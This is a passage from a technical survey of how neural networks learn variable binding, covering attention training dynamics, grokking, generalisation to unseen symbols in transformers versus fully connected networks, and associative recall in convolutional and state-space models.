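$$B_{ij} = P(i)\left(P(j \mid i) - \frac{1}{|V|}\right)$$

   Each step of size $\eta$ adds about $\eta B$, so after $s$ steps the output matrix is close to $s\eta B$.

2. The value matrices determine what attention copies. They have no effect while the output matrix is zero, so they start learning one step later. After $k$ steps the output matrix has size $k\eta$, and the next step changes the value matrices by an amount proportional to $\eta \cdot k\eta$. Adding this up over $s$ steps gives $\frac{s(s-1)}{2}\eta^2$.

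3. The query-key matrices determine where attention reads. Changing them makes a difference only if the value and output matrices can already turn what attention reads into a prediction. Their update therefore contains the product of the two earlier sizes:

$$\eta \cdot k\eta \cdot \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\eta^2$$

   The total over all steps is proportional to $\eta^4$.

After five steps at a learning rate of 0.005, these factors are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. Attention starts to learn which positions to attend to only after the rest of the network can use the information it retrieves.

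Each factor multiplies a matrix of word statistics. For the output matrix, this is just $B$, which connects "red" with "truck". The value matrices combine $B$ with a table that connects words with those that tend to occur earlier in the same text, such as "fish" with "pond". The query-key matrices also use a measure of which words tend to follow the same words, as "happy" and "sad" do. They favour earlier words that help to predict the next word, given what the value and output matrices have already learned.

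Im and colleagues prove that the weights stay near these formulas for a short time. For a three-layer model that reads 200 tokens, with a learning rate of 0.005, their proof covers only five training steps. In their informal statement of the theorem, the margin of error for the attention weights is more than 1,000 times the factor above, so the result is informative about those weights only if the matrix of word statistics is very large.

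Their experiments are more convincing. They trained a three-layer model of this kind on simple children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a learning rate of 0.005, the similarity between the predicted and learned weights stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data, where 1 means they point in the same direction. At ten times that rate, the similarity was at least 0.9 after 30 passes and above 0.7 after 100. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00, the loss from guessing uniformly among the 3,000 words, to 5.35.

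They also compared the formulas with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with MLP layers and many heads. Early in training, the model's word associations agreed strongly with the formulas in almost every layer. This agreement later weakened, starting in the earlier layers. They examined individual heads in three layers, and those in the middle layer specialised fastest.

None of this is variable binding yet. A learned link between "fish" and "pond" comes from co-occurrence and stays the same regardless of the information about fish in the input. The formulas also have the same form in every layer, whereas an induction head requires two layers with different functions. The analysis explains a starting point in which the output and value matrices can already use information and attention has begun to give more weight to informative words.

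### Competition from easier patterns

In Wu and colleagues' programs, the answer is only about one token in 70. Most of the others are symbols such as equals signs, which are easy to predict from their position. Zhao and Du (2026) argue in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that such easy patterns make it harder for a model to learn links between variables.

Their argument has two parts. The first concerns curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move in a certain direction. Zhao and Du assume that curvature is much higher for syntax than for links between variables, so syntax dominates the gradient. Near the best weights, the gradient in each direction is roughly

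$$g_k = \lambda_k e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the remaining error and $\lambda_k$ the curvature. With a learning rate of 0.01, a curvature of 50 halves the error in one step, while a curvature of 1 reduces it by only 1%. But in this approximation the two directions don't affect each other. It explains why learning the links is slow, but not why learning the syntax would suppress it.

The other part of the argument does involve suppression. Let $A_j$ be the attention weight on position $j$, $s_j$ its score, and $g_j$ now the effect of that weight on the loss. Then

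$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = A_j \left( g_j - \sum_k A_k\, g_k \right)$$

If a head gives nearly all its attention to a semicolon, then $A_j$ is close to zero for the variable it should be reading, and so is the gradient that would raise that variable's score. When the semicolon's score is 4 higher than the variable's, the variable's weight is about 0.018. When it is 8 higher, the weight is about 0.0003 and learning is over 50 times slower. This slowdown follows from the softmax, but it can cause the plateaus in real models only if the heads that later bind variables start out attending mostly to syntax.

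Zhao and Du tested this by changing the training of small transformers on simple code. Removing either the gradients from syntactic tokens or the syntactic markers in the programs made the models learn the links sooner. Adding noise to the gradients from variables made them learn the links later. These results support the claim that syntax competes with binding, but they do not distinguish the softmax effect from the simpler explanation that less of the gradient goes to syntax.

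Zhao and Du also measured how closely the updates to attention in the small language model Pythia-160M matched the ideal update for linking a variable to its source. The match was near zero at first, spiked around step 5,000, collapsed, and then rose steadily from step 20,000. They equate grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data, with the point where this match crosses a threshold. But a network that groks has already learned everything easy in its training data, so competition from syntax can't explain the delay.

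The theory also suggests a remedy. In each of two large models, Zhao and Du found the eight heads that attended most strongly from a variable to its definition. They then fine-tuned those heads to prefer the definition over syntactic tokens, and tested the models on filling in a missing variable name in real code. The table shows the scores, including those for a simpler method that sharpens attention without indicating where it should go.

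| | Original | Eight binding heads off | Eight random heads off | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sharper attention | Zhao and Du's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.343 | 0.351 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.884 |

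The method gained more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning in every row, but its gains were small, and sharper attention alone produced 59% to 83% of them. The method also gives the heads the location of the right definition, so its success doesn't show what limited these heads during their original training.

Zhao and Du expect written-out reasoning to help for a related reason. If a model has to predict each intermediate value as text, every link in a chain gets its own error signal, so the model can learn that link before the later ones work. In Pythia-160M, the gradient at the true source of an answer weakened relative to the gradient at a distractor as chains got longer, but it stayed strong when the intermediate steps were written out.

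### Generalising after a perfect fit

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers on some of the possible problems in tasks such as modular arithmetic. The networks soon got every training problem right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later in training, accuracy on the other problems rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues studied similar networks and traced the change to the circle method of addition, which forms gradually while the network still relies on memorised answers.

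Grokking differs from the plateau in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where the model was stuck at 56% and still making errors that could drive further learning. In grokking, the training loss is already close to its minimum, so something other than training errors has to favour the general solution.

The best-supported candidate is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w) - \eta\lambda w$$

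Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. Memorisation needs weights for every stored answer, while a general method uses the same weights for all of them and can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Suppose the network needs a lead of 6 for the right answer, and each unit of weight adds 1 to the lead in the memorising part but 3 in the general part. Memorising alone then takes a weight of 6, while the general method takes a weight of 2. Weight decay effectively penalises the square of the weight, which is 36 for memorising and 4 for the general method.

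The solution with the lowest total penalty, however, combines 0.6 units of memorising with 1.8 of the general method, for a penalty of 3.6. So weight decay can favour a general method without completely removing memorising.

Weight decay probably didn't cause Wu and colleagues' model to learn to bind. They set both $\eta$ and $\lambda$ to at most 0.0001. The standard implementation of their optimiser multiplies the two, so the decay would have shrunk the weights by less than 0.1% over all of training. The errors that the shortcut left are enough to explain why the model kept learning.

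Another proposal is that simple solutions are easier to find because they fill a larger region of the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. Many of the weights in a simple solution can vary without changing the output. For example, if a hidden unit is never active, its outgoing weights can take any value. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, makes this precise for an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities. Nobody has established that the theory applies to gradient descent, which follows a single path.

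### A preference for few inputs

Edelman and colleagues prove a different kind of preference, for functions that depend on only $s$ of the $T$ tokens in the input, where $s$ is much smaller than $T$. A transformer with weights of limited size can represent such functions, and the number of examples it needs to generalise grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

A simple count shows why a logarithm is plausible. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when three hidden bits out of 400 are all 1. There are about 10.6 million ways to choose the three bits, and

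$$\log_2 \binom{400}{3} \approx 23.3$$

Each yes-or-no label provides at most one bit of information, so identifying the right three of 400 input bits takes at least 24 examples. For 800 input bits, the minimum is 27. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments with 400 input bits, a transformer overfitted with 100 examples and learned the correct rule with 200. The number of examples it needed grew more slowly than the input length.

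The theorem assumes fixed position vectors. If the network learns them freely, the bound can grow in proportion to $T$ instead. The bound can also grow exponentially with the number of layers unless the weight matrices are small enough. The theorem concerns only how well a network generalises once it fits the data with small weights, and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find such weights.

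The functions in these examples also read the same few positions in every input, as a fixed slot does. Binding reads few positions too, but the names in the input determine which ones. A preference for functions that depend on few positions therefore helps explain why attention ignores most distractors, but not why it would learn to follow variables.

### Is training a search for programs?

Some researchers think this reflects a general principle that deep learning works because it searches for short programs that explain the data. Their ideal is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program and gives a program of $n$ bits a starting weight of about $2^{-n}$. A program that lists the answers to all 3,481 sums modulo 59 takes about 20,000 bits, while one that adds takes far fewer, so the adding program gets a vastly larger starting weight. Solomonoff induction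 is impossible to compute, but they hypothesise that gradient descent does something similar with a practical amount of computation.

Supporters of the view that gradient descent finds short programs point to the algorithms that researchers have found inside networks, and to the fact that the same networks generalise on real labels but memorise random ones. They attribute this difference to real data having a short explanation, which random labels lack. They acknowledge that, because programs are discrete and weights are continuous, nobody can yet say exactly where one program ends and another begins as the weights change. They also acknowledge that nobody has explained how the small steps of gradient descent could find short programs when every known way of searching for them directly takes exponential time or longer.

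In a 2026 online discussion of the idea, a critic objected to the name because "program synthesis" is already an established field, whose standard techniques include the brute-force search that gradient descent is supposed to avoid. When the critic substituted "Solomonoff induction", the claim that networks favour fairly simple solutions made of reusable parts seemed almost obvious. However, the critic expected training to find a fairly simple solution rather than the simplest one, and expected the trained network to resemble a product of evolution, modular in many ways but with fragile connections between its parts. A defender replied that many researchers do not find the claim obvious.

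Wu and colleagues' model fits the critic's expectation better than it fits the idea that gradient descent searches for the shortest program. The model's general mechanism could presumably handle answers on line 1 too, so a shorter program would leave out the line-1 rule. Gradient descent kept the rule and added the general mechanism, and the combination fails on some input programs that are shorter than those in training.

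## Lookup tables and fully connected networks on unseen symbols

A simple task shows how transformers differ from other learners. The learner receives two symbols and must output +1 if they are the same and −1 if they are different. Suppose the training data contain the pairs AA, BB, AB and BA, and the test pairs are CC and CD, where neither C nor D occurs in training. A learner that has acquired the rule outputs +1 for CC and −1 for CD.

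### Answering from stored examples

A lookup table has no entry for CC or CD, so it gives either no answer or the same default answer to both.

A nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the most similar training example, so its answer depends on how we represent the symbols. The simplest choice is a one-hot vector, which has one component per symbol. With four symbols, A is (1,0,0,0) and C is (0,0,1,0). A pair is two such vectors joined end to end. CC differs from all four training pairs in both halves, so its squared distance to each is 4. The same is true of CD, so both pairs produce the same four-way tie, with two votes for each label. Replacing only one symbol also produces a tie, because AC is equally close to AA and AB.

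Kernel methods use all the training examples and weight them by similarity:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, K(x, x_i)$$

Here $K$ measures the similarity of two inputs, and training chooses the weights $c_i$. Suppose the similarity is 1 if two pairs agree in both positions, 0.4 if they agree in one and 0.2 if they agree in neither. Weights of 2.5 for the matching pairs and −2.5 for the others then fit the training data exactly. For AA, the sum is 2.5 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.4) = 1. CC and CD both have a similarity of 0.2 to every training pair, so the positive and negative terms cancel and both outputs are 0. More training data without C or D would still give CC and CD the same output, because they would be equally similar to each example.

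### Weights that never train

A fully connected network is not restricted to a fixed measure of similarity, but one-hot inputs cause it the same trouble. A hidden unit in its first layer computes $w \cdot x$, and each training example $x_i$ changes $w$ by a multiple of $x_i$. After training, the unit's response to a new input $x'$ is

$$w \cdot x' = w_0 \cdot x' - \eta \sum_i g_i\,(x_i \cdot x')$$

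where $w_0$ is the random starting value and $g_i$ is the error signal that reached the unit. If $x'$ contains only unseen symbols, every $x_i \cdot x'$ is zero. The weights for C and D have received no gradient, and the unit responds to CC and CD exactly as it did before training. (Weight decay would shrink these random responses but not make them informative.)

The later layers do change, but for the test pairs they receive only this random response. For CC, it is the sum of a random weight for C in first place and another for C in second place. For CD, the second weight is instead for D in second place, drawn from the same random distribution. A particular network may answer CC and CD differently, but the answers are the same on average over random starting weights. *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?* (2016), which uses a version of this task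 with two-letter words, therefore compares average scores over many training runs.

The network may have learned to compare A in first place with A in second place, but it can't transfer this to C. As *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks* (2018) points out, a fully connected network has no prior information about which input units stand for the same symbol. It would learn just as easily from data with all the symbols in second place renamed.

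Boix-Adserà and colleagues turn this into a proof. Exchange the input units for C and D in second place only, which turns CC into CD. No training example uses these units, so training proceeds exactly as before, and the starting weights are as likely to take one arrangement as the other. The average output $a$ must therefore be the same for CC and CD. Since the correct answers are +1 and −1, the average squared error on at least one of them is no less than

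$$\tfrac14\,(1 - (-1))^2 = 1$$

A network that always answered 0 would do just as well. The result holds for any depth, number of training steps and amount of data, as long as enough symbols remain unseen. It also holds for Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.

Their theorem covers tasks in which every token can vary. The argument seems to extend to programs such as `a=1; b=-1; print(a)`, since swapping the units that represent two unseen names in the print statement would also leave training unchanged.

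The proof is only about training, since some weights give the right answers for any finite set of symbols. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) constructs such weights for a small network that compares two numbers. The network outputs "same" when the numbers differ by less than a threshold, which can be made small enough to classify any finite set of inputs correctly. But some other pair of different numbers will always differ by less than the threshold, and the network will wrongly label them "same".

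### How a transformer compares new symbols

Boix-Adserà and colleagues' positive result applies to tasks made from templates, which are strings of ordinary tokens and wildcards. Different wildcards must stand for different tokens, and a wildcard can't stand for a token that is already in the template. So ααβST matches QQRST, but not QQQST or QQSST. The task of comparing two symbols has the templates αα and αβ. Training examples come from picking a template at random and filling in its wildcards at random. The label depends only on the template.

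When the labels are numbers, Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a transformer's error on any string that matches a template is at most

$$C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

This bound fails for a random training sample with probability at most $\delta + e^{-cn}$. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and $C$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the task. The diversity $\rho$ is high when no single token fills the wildcards often. If the two symbols in αβ come from a set of $m$ equally common symbols, each symbol appears in $2/m$ of the pairs, so $\rho$ is $m/2$. Making the term with $\rho$ ten times smaller therefore takes 100 times as many symbols.

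The proof assumes that no string matches two templates and that every string ends in a special marker. The transformer has one layer and is infinitely wide, and its MLP layer uses a cosine activation. Training changes only the final layer, so the other weights keep their random starting values.

If only its final layer is trained, this transformer is a kernel method, which means it computes each answer from stored training examples, weighted by their similarity to the input. It still generalises to symbols that none of those examples contain, because of how it measures similarity. So success on unseen symbols isn't enough to show that a network has stopped relying on stored examples.

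A simplified attention head shows how the transformer's similarity differs from the one above. Suppose the head reads equally from both positions and adds up half of each symbol's vector. If the vectors $u$ and $v$ have length 1, the squared length of the result is

$$\left| \tfrac12 u + \tfrac12 v \right|^2 = \tfrac12\,(1 + u \cdot v)$$

The squared length of the two vectors' average is 1 when the symbols are the same and 0.5 when their vectors are at right angles, whatever the symbols are. The MLP layer can respond to this difference, so CC can be more similar to AA than to AB even though it shares no symbol with either. The fully connected network instead joins the two vectors end to end, which gives a squared length of 2 in both cases.

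The transformer keeps this advantage with one-hot vectors because its similarity formula uses their inner products, which are exactly 1 for the same symbol and 0 for different ones. One-hot vectors handicap the fully connected network only because it has separate weights for each position and no mechanism for comparing positions.

The smaller the difference in similarity, the more data the transformer needs. Suppose two pairs with no symbols in common have a similarity of 0.6 if both are matching pairs, 0.45 if neither is, and 0.5 if only one is. To output +1 for CC and −1 for CD, the weights on the matching training pairs must add up to 47.5 and those on the others to −55. If the similarities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 instead, totals of 2.5 and −2.5 would be enough. Large weights amplify noise in the labels and accidental patterns in the training sample, and averaging these out takes a lot of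 data.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues call the amount of training data their transformers need "astonishingly large". They also trained every layer of ordinary two-layer transformers on short programs, then tested them on programs with new variable names. Loss on the new names fell as the training set grew, but the transformers began to generalise well only with a very large number of examples for such a simple task. Even these results somewhat overstate how well the transformers generalise, because the researchers chose the best of 1,000 training epochs using a validation set with other unseen names, which wouldn't be possible with only the training names.

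### Matching names that training never saw

Their proposed remedy adds one trainable number $a$ to each attention head, so that the score between positions $i$ and $j$ becomes

$$x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K + aI)\, x_j$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The extra term is $a\,(x_i \cdot x_j)$, which is large when the two positions hold the same symbol. It works for a new symbol as soon as $a$ has grown, because $a$ isn't tied to any symbol. On several template tasks this reduced the data needed by a factor of about ten.

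*Assign and Add* suggests why an ordinary head needs so many names. In its analysis, training adds a term $u_v u_v^\top$ to the score matrix for every variable $v$ it has seen. If the names have random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, a new name's match score with itself is about $n/d$ after training on $n$ names, and a familiar name's is about 1 higher. With 12 names and 128 dimensions, the scores are about 0.09 for a new name and 1.09 for a familiar one. With 1,024 names, they are about 8 and 9, while the score between two different new names is typically only about 0.75 above or below zero. So as the number of names grows, a lookup learned name by name gradually turns into one that works for any name. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also found that smaller token vectors generally gave better results at 1,024 examples, which fits this explanation.

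Training on ordinary text can also provide part of the remedy. A pretrained GPT-2 generalised better on a template task than the same network started from random weights. Several of the pretrained network's heads had matrices with a strong diagonal, as if training had already added a multiple of $I$.

### When the answer is a new symbol

Outputting an unseen symbol is harder than comparing it. The simplest such task is copying the input, where training contains A → A and B → B and the test is D → D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyse a network that has only an attention layer and uses the same vectors to read and predict tokens. With a single input token, the heads can attend only to that token, so only the matrix $W_O W_V$, which determines what they copy, matters. Training adds terms like $u_A u_A^\top$ and $u_B u_B^\top$ to this matrix. If the vector for D is almost at right angles to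 those for A and B, these terms contribute almost nothing to the output for D.

In high dimensions, random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles to each other. The researchers prove that, as the dimension grows without limit, the loss on the unseen symbol stops improving even while the loss on the training symbols falls. The proof covers only the start of training, so it doesn't show that a finite network could never learn to copy. But in their experiments, copying got worse as the dimension increased from 64 to 4,096, even though larger models usually do better.

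Again, one trainable number per head, $b$, corrects the problem. Replacing $W_O W_V$ with $W_O W_V + bI$ lets the head pass on any vector it reads, including one absent from the training data. A residual connection also passes a vector on unchanged, but only at the same position, whereas the $bI$ term carries it from wherever the head attends. With both changes, a GPT-2-sized model trained on Wikipedia text improved slightly. Its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token, fell from 16.83 to 16.40 on the larger of two datasets. The changes added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million.

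The failure probably matters less for large language models than for these small models. A large language model normally writes an unfamiliar name as a sequence of familiar tokens, so it rarely has to output a token it has never trained on.

### Giving the fully connected network an embedding

Boix-Adserà and colleagues gave their transformers token vectors but fed one-hot vectors into the fully connected network. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, object that this made the comparison unfair. They put a randomly initialised embedding matrix in front of the fully connected network. The matrix turns each symbol into a vector, and C gets the same vector whether it comes first or second.

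This breaks the proof, because C and D can no longer be exchanged in second place alone. An exchange now affects both positions and turns CC into DD, which has the same label. The transformer may therefore succeed on this task more because it uses the same weights at every position than because it can select which positions to read. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) makes a related point about copying binary digits, the problem Marcus used to argue against connectionism. Nothing in a standard fully connected network favours copying over other mappings, whereas repeating the same weights at every position makes a network treat all digits alike.

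Tong and Pehlevan trained a network with four hidden layers on half of the symbols and tested it on the other half. It did clearly better than chance with more than about 512 symbols in total, and was almost perfect with more than about 4,096. So a fully connected network can learn to compare unseen symbols, but in this experiment it too needed to train on many different symbols.

Random vectors are rarely at exactly right angles, so the overlap $x_i \cdot x'$ in the gradient formula is usually not zero, and what the network learns about familiar symbols affects its response to new ones. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) compares three ways to represent symbols. Networks generalised, though imperfectly, when each symbol was a pattern of three active bits, which different symbols can share. They failed with one-hot vectors and with a second set of vectors that were at right angles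 to one another but not one-hot.

A small construction in Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, shows how such a network can make the comparison. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the sums of the components of the two symbols' vectors. Four hidden units are enough to compute

$$f = |s_1 + s_2| - \rho\,|s_1 - s_2|$$

where $\rho$ is now a fixed positive number, and a positive $f$ means "same". If the symbols match, the second term is zero and $f$ is positive. If they don't, a large $\rho$ usually makes $f$ negative. With $\rho = 10$ and sums of 0.5 and −0.2, $f$ is 0.3 − 7 = −6.7. With sums of 0.5 and 0.45 it is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, and the network wrongly answers "same". For random vectors, the probability of getting a non-matching pair right is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\rho$, or about 94% for $\rho = 10$.

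How many symbols training needs to find a solution like this depends on how much the hidden layer changes. Tong and Pehlevan call learning "rich" if it changes a lot and "lazy" if it barely moves from its random start. Lazy networks are essentially kernel methods. For these, the researchers prove an upper bound on the error which implies that, at worst, the number of training symbols has to grow with the square of the vectors' dimension. For rich networks, an approximate calculation gives a test accuracy of

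$$\frac12 + \frac12\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2(L^2 - L)}{13(\pi - 2)}}\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of training symbols, at least three, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Five symbols give about 97%, whatever the dimension. The formula rests on a heuristic argument, but it agreed very well with simulations. Faint overlaps are enough in this network because it has no bias terms, so shrinking an input shrinks the output without changing its sign.

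Five symbols is far fewer than the thousands in the earlier experiment. The earlier network was deeper and trained differently, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of rich learning. Still, they make it hard to argue that fully connected networks inherently need more symbols than transformers. The 2025 experiments also included pairs of images. Rich networks needed fewer training patterns than lazy ones to judge whether two unfamiliar patterns of black and white squares matched. But the richest network did worst on photographs from unfamiliar categories, perhaps because it overfitted.

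### Learning a task from examples in the input

Comparing two symbols is far simpler than most of what transformers do. Tong and Pehlevan also tested in-context learning, where the input contains worked examples and the network has to apply the same pattern to a new case without changing its weights. In their regression task, each input contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = x_i \cdot \beta$ plus some noise, followed by a new $x$. Every input uses a different $\beta$, so the network can't memorise it and has to estimate it from the pairs.

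Their classification task is closer to variable binding. The network is given points from several clusters, each with its cluster's label, and has to label a new point from one of the same clusters. Fully connected networks trained on enough different clusters also succeeded when the researchers swapped the labels or introduced new clusters, so that the correct label was available only in the input.

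Three more tasks come from psychology. In match-to-sample, the network picks which of five points on a circle is closest to a given point. In the other two, it picks the odd one out of six points, which lies outside a cluster in one task and off a line in the other. The table compares fully connected networks with transformers trained with the same total computation.

| Task | Fully connected network at equal compute | Under other conditions |
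|---|---|---|
| Regression | About equal, slightly worse at low compute | Fails with more than 26 examples per input |
| Classification | About equal, slightly better at low compute | Still about equal with more examples per input |
| Match-to-sample | Clearly better | Copes with circles of a new size, unlike the transformer |
| Odd one out, cluster | Clearly better | Copes when the odd point is further away, while the transformer gets worse |
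| Odd one out, line | Slightly better | Better on almost all new distances |

In regression with long inputs, the fully connected network did little better than always answering zero, even when Tong and Pehlevan trained it on inputs of that length. But they found that the MLP-Mixer stayed close to the best possible accuracy on long inputs. This network also has no attention, and alternates between MLPs applied across positions and MLPs applied within each position. So the fully connected network's failure doesn't show that long inputs require attention.

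For the last three tasks, the researchers also built a network that receives only the inner products between points. On match-to-sample and the cluster task, it learned with less computation than either of the other two networks. On the line task, it failed until they added two more layers. Built-in comparisons therefore help a great deal when they suit the task, and the $aI$ term also provides such comparisons in a transformer.

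These results are evidence against the idea that only attention can use information from the input in this way. The classification result even suggests that a fully connected network can link a point to a label and retrieve the label later, which we would expect mainly from transformers on the binding account. However, the main version of the task had only two clusters per input, and accuracy alone doesn't show how the network solved it. The three psychology tasks use points in a plane, where a new point is never far from one in the training data, so a smooth function can do well on them without any general rule about symbols.

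The conditions also favoured the fully connected network, which had an unlimited supply of fresh training data. Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to do better when data are scarce. In their experiments, transformers switched from stored answers to using the input at a somewhat lower diversity of training tasks than the fully connected network did. Tong and Pehlevan tested only artificial problems, and leave open how the two kinds of network would compare on real tasks at scale.

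Unlike attention, the layer after the embedding in a fully connected network still has separate weights for each position. This doesn't matter in the two-symbol task, which has only one pair of positions to compare. In a program, where the name in the print statement could match a name on any earlier line, the network would have to learn each comparison separately.

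## Attention and convolution at recalling from text

Unlike a fully connected network, a convolution applies what it learns at every position, but only to words a fixed distance apart. Text provides the most direct test of how much this restriction matters, because researchers can train convolutional and attention-based language models on the same text.

The skill that separates them most clearly is associative recall. Given several pairs of keys and values and then one of the keys, the model has to return its value. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, use a version with several queries:

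`A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?`

The answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. This is a simple form of variable binding, with no chains or reassignment. At the second `A`, the answer is nine places back. A filter that always reads nine places back gets this right, but at the second `B` it returns 2, the value of `E`.

### What gates add

Gated convolutions, which several language models of the early 2020s used, multiply the result of a convolution by the current token's vector, component by component. Without its bias terms, the simplified version that Arora and colleagues analyse is

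$$y_i = (W u_i) \odot \sum_{r \ge 0} h_r \odot u_{i-r}$$

where $u_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $h_r$ is the learned filter for distance $r$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching components.

Suppose the tokens are one-hot vectors, $W$ leaves them unchanged, and the filter reads only from ten places back. At the second `A`, the token ten places back is also `A`, so the gate's product is non-zero. At the second `B`, the token ten places back is `E`, so the product is zero. The product is therefore non-zero only when the two tokens match, and a later layer can use it to control whether the value nine places back passes through.

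But this tests only one distance, and covering the others takes more components or more layers. Arora and colleagues trained two-layer networks on inputs of 64 to 512 tokens, and the gated convolutions exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many components as the input had tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with 64 components. When they instead computed the convolution's filter from the input, so that it peaked at the distances between matching tokens, the number of components it needed hardly grew with input length. This is good evidence that the fixed distances cause the difficulty.

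### The same text, different networks

*Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) presented a gated convolution as the first attention-free convolutional design to match GPT-style models on ordinary text, using 20% less computation. Such models had also passed tests of associative recall, but those tests used few symbols and only one query per input, at a fixed position. According to *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), many similar designs now solve the original task almost perfectly.

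Arora and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of words that had occurred earlier in the same input but at most 1,250 times in training. These made up 6.4% of tokens. The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of the models with about 360 million parameters. The paper classifies RWKV, Hyena and H3 as gated convolutions.

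| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |
| Convolution without gates | 13.13 | 13.27 | 13.12 |

Recall tokens accounted for an average of 82% of the gap between the gated models and attention. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model 20 times its size (2.41 against 3.43). The 82% may be somewhat too high. Arora and colleagues report a share of 98% for the Hyena model in the table, but the perplexities and the 6.4% imply about 65%. The reported share is only 40% for the convolution without gates, because it also predicts the other tokens worse.

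### A memory of fixed size

Other alternatives to attention read the text from left to right and keep a summary of it, called the state, whose size never changes. State-space models such as Mamba work this way, as does linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. In its simplest form, linear attention updates its state $S$ and reads from it as follows:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

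This is Smolensky's sum of outer products, with keys as roles and values as fillers, so its bindings interfere in the same way.

The number of bits in a fixed-size state limits how much it can store. If 1,000 keys each have a 10-bit value, there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible lists of values, so storing the values alone takes 10,000 bits. With fewer bits, at least two different lists must leave the network in the same state, so it gives the same answers for both. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to limit how reliably a network can copy. A network with a state of $b$ bits reproduces a random string of $n$ bits correctly with a probability below $2^{b-n}$. With 9,990 bits, it would get all 1,000 values right less than once in 1,024 attempts, although it could still answer most single queries.

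Attention avoids this limit because its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues describe a two-layer transformer that copies a string by looking up the last $n$ tokens of its output in the original and writing the token that follows them there. This is an induction head that matches $n$ tokens instead of one. It can fail only if some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the original. For a random string of length $L$ over $D$ symbols, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, which is under 1% for 300 random letters and $n = 5$.

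The transformers that Jelassi and colleagues trained seem to use this method. When the researchers planted repeated runs in the strings, accuracy began to fall only when the runs reached five tokens.

### Copying strings and phone books

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. To learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba. In another experiment, the models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens until they made no errors. On longer strings, Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while a transformer with a suitable way of encoding position was nearly perfect at 1,000 tokens. Transformers with a common alternative encoding did much worse, so attention alone doesn't guarantee generalisation to longer inputs.

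They also compared pretrained Pythia transformers with Mamba models trained on the same text. Each model read a made-up phone book and had to give one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) beat the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion), even though the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting text.

Fixed-state models can lose this disadvantage when the key comes before the string. When Jelassi and colleagues used this order, the models generalised perfectly to longer strings and beat some of the transformers. They could match the key as they read the string, without storing the rest. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) cites a similar result for language models, which closed most of the recall gap when the question came before the text. So these models can match a key and return its value, but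 they struggle to store every pair for a later question.

### Room for more than they use

The bit limit can't explain the phone-book result, because a large Mamba model's state has room for far more than 70 entries. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much such a state can hold in practice. Their networks could retrieve about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. At that rate, 1,000 pairs take 32,000 numbers, far more than the bit limit requires. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) finds that the accuracy of a simplified Mamba with several layers depends on the state size multiplied by the number of layers.

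Lindqvist and Orvieto took a single layer of the size used in a small language model and trained it directly on recall. It retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

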